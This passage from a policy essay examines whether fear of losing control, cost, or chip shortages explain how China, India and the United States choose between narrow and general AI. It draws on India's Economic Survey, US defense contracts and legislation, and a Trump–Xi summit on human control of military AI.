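Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab also finds that the supply of chips influences ideas about AGI. In an essay that Thompson quotes, she observes that Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans are more likely to imagine sudden, explosive progress in software. Each expectation matches the country's strengths, since China has a strong robotics industry but few advanced chips, while the United States has many advanced chips but a weaker robotics industry.

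The chip shortage therefore explains some of China's emphasis on applications, even if fear played no part. It can't explain all of it, because Sheehan's account of Xi's views would make sense even if chips were plentiful. But the planned study of giant computing clusters suggests that Beijing wants more computing power, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to do without large general models.

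### India's small models

India has made the clearest official argument for specialised AI. *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of India's Economic Survey for 2025–26, recommends "application-specific, small models" for particular industries over trying to match the largest general models. The survey is the finance ministry's annual advice to the government and does not have the force of law.

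India's reasons are mainly practical. Training the most advanced models takes more money than the country can easily spare, and data centres would compete with households for electricity and water. Export controls make the best chips hard to get. Small models can run on phones and ordinary computers, so hospitals and government offices could use them without sending their data elsewhere.

The survey also separates the effects of money and chips by simulating companies that want to build data centres over ten years. In the basic version, companies wait for finance at first, but later they wait mostly for chips. Another version makes loans and investment easier to get and raises annual demand growth from 24% to 32%. More companies can then afford to build, so more end up waiting for chips. The survey presents this as a stress test, not a forecast, but the result suggests that money alone would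 not let India catch up.

The survey's reasons do include a fear of losing control to other people. The survey warns that users of a foreign company's model can't know when the company changes it or how the change affects its behaviour, and that foreign governments could use India's dependence as leverage. A large general model that India owned and ran itself would remove much of that fear.

The chapter's safety section supports a national safety institute and discusses biological weapons and models that flatter their users. It also lists uses of AI that the government should restrict, including facial recognition and predictive policing. Both are fairly narrow tasks, so the survey does not assume that narrow systems are safe.

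Even this preference is not quite for narrow systems, since a small language model adapted to give farmers advice could still answer many other questions. India is also paying for larger models. PIB, the Indian government's press office, reports that the state-backed BharatGen project is developing models with billions to trillions of parameters, and that startups building Indian models can get up to 25% of their computing costs covered. India would have no reason to subsidise general AI if it were avoiding it out of fear.

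### The United States

The United States has the money and chips that India lacks, so its choices are a better test of whether fear of general AI leads a state to choose narrow AI. Its government has mostly chosen general AI. In 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, partly to develop agents for national security. The department's targeting system, Maven, later reportedly used Anthropic's Claude.

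On 29 September 2026, the Trump White House and leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safety commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The commitments cover how companies manage AI, and the companies can still build general systems.

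An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that regulators had 60 days to write a new statutory definition. *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the order leaves the legal definition unchanged. Official language now uses the same name for a hurricane model and a system far beyond human ability, so an official who wanted the first and feared the second would need other words to distinguish them.

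Trump said in early November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). Sheehan told Thompson that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, expects a Chinese superintelligence to be able to destroy America's nuclear and cyber capabilities, though specialists in nuclear security find this hard to believe. A government that thinks this way has a strong reason to build general AI even if it would rather not.

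Some legislators want to choose differently. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

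A ban based on particular traits would still allow AI systems with none of them. The ban seems unlikely to affect AlphaFold and the hurricane model, but the headline of Reason's article suggests that it would affect many current general models. The bill is therefore the nearest thing in American politics to the choice that Tegmark and Aguirre recommend. Casar has since given priority to a smaller ban on AI that builds better AI, which would still allow general models that people improve themselves.

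### The Shenzhen summit

Tegmark thought that once the United States and China had each decided to hold back, they could agree on shared standards. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI, and Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November.

The next day, Trump said they had agreed on "some joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI. China's short written account includes Xi's principle that AI should stay under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement on military decisions.

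That omission makes the promise hard to apply. In November 2024 the White House stated in writing that Xi and President Biden wanted people to control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement seems to cover far more decisions, but without a text nobody can tell which ones, or whether an officer who approves a computer's suggestion in a few seconds counts as "involved".

Neither leader announced a limit on general AI. A rule about human involvement restricts autonomy, which appears from the arguments about control to be more dangerous than generality. The rule would apply to both a narrow program that picks targets and a general model that plans a campaign, so a state could follow it without giving up either kind of system.

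### Which reason fits the record

The three countries differ in how much each reason seems to matter:

| Country | Fear of losing control | Cost | Lack of chips | What the government has done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | explicit in official documents since 2024 | a reason to use computing power efficiently | an admitted bottleneck | spreads general models and explores AGI |
| India | not a main reason for choosing small models | a main reason | a main reason | recommends small models and also funds large ones |
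| United States | strong among some legislators and researchers | little obstacle | little obstacle | buys and promotes general models |

India, which has the least money and computing power of the three countries, makes the strongest case for specialised systems. China warns about loss of control while putting agents into its economy. If fear of losing control were the main reason for choosing narrow AI, China should favour it more than India does. Three countries are too few to prove a rule, and they differ in many other ways, but this is much closer to the pattern that would count against the claim.

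Governments may prefer narrow AI but pursue general AI because of rivalry. As in the trust dilemma described earlier, two governments that both want to stick to narrow AI may still build general systems if neither trusts the other enough. Xi's call to "win the advantage" and Trump's worry about falling behind are consistent with this explanation, but also with simply wanting general AI. Any preference for narrow AI has so far been too weak to decide policy, but we can't tell from the record how strong it would be without rivals.

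These governments also haven't yet had to decide whether to use a system that equals people at nearly everything. China could put language models in its ministries today and still refuse AGI later. If China banned self-improving AI even in the state's own laboratories, that would be good evidence that it was refusing AGI, especially if it adopted the ban after getting enough chips.
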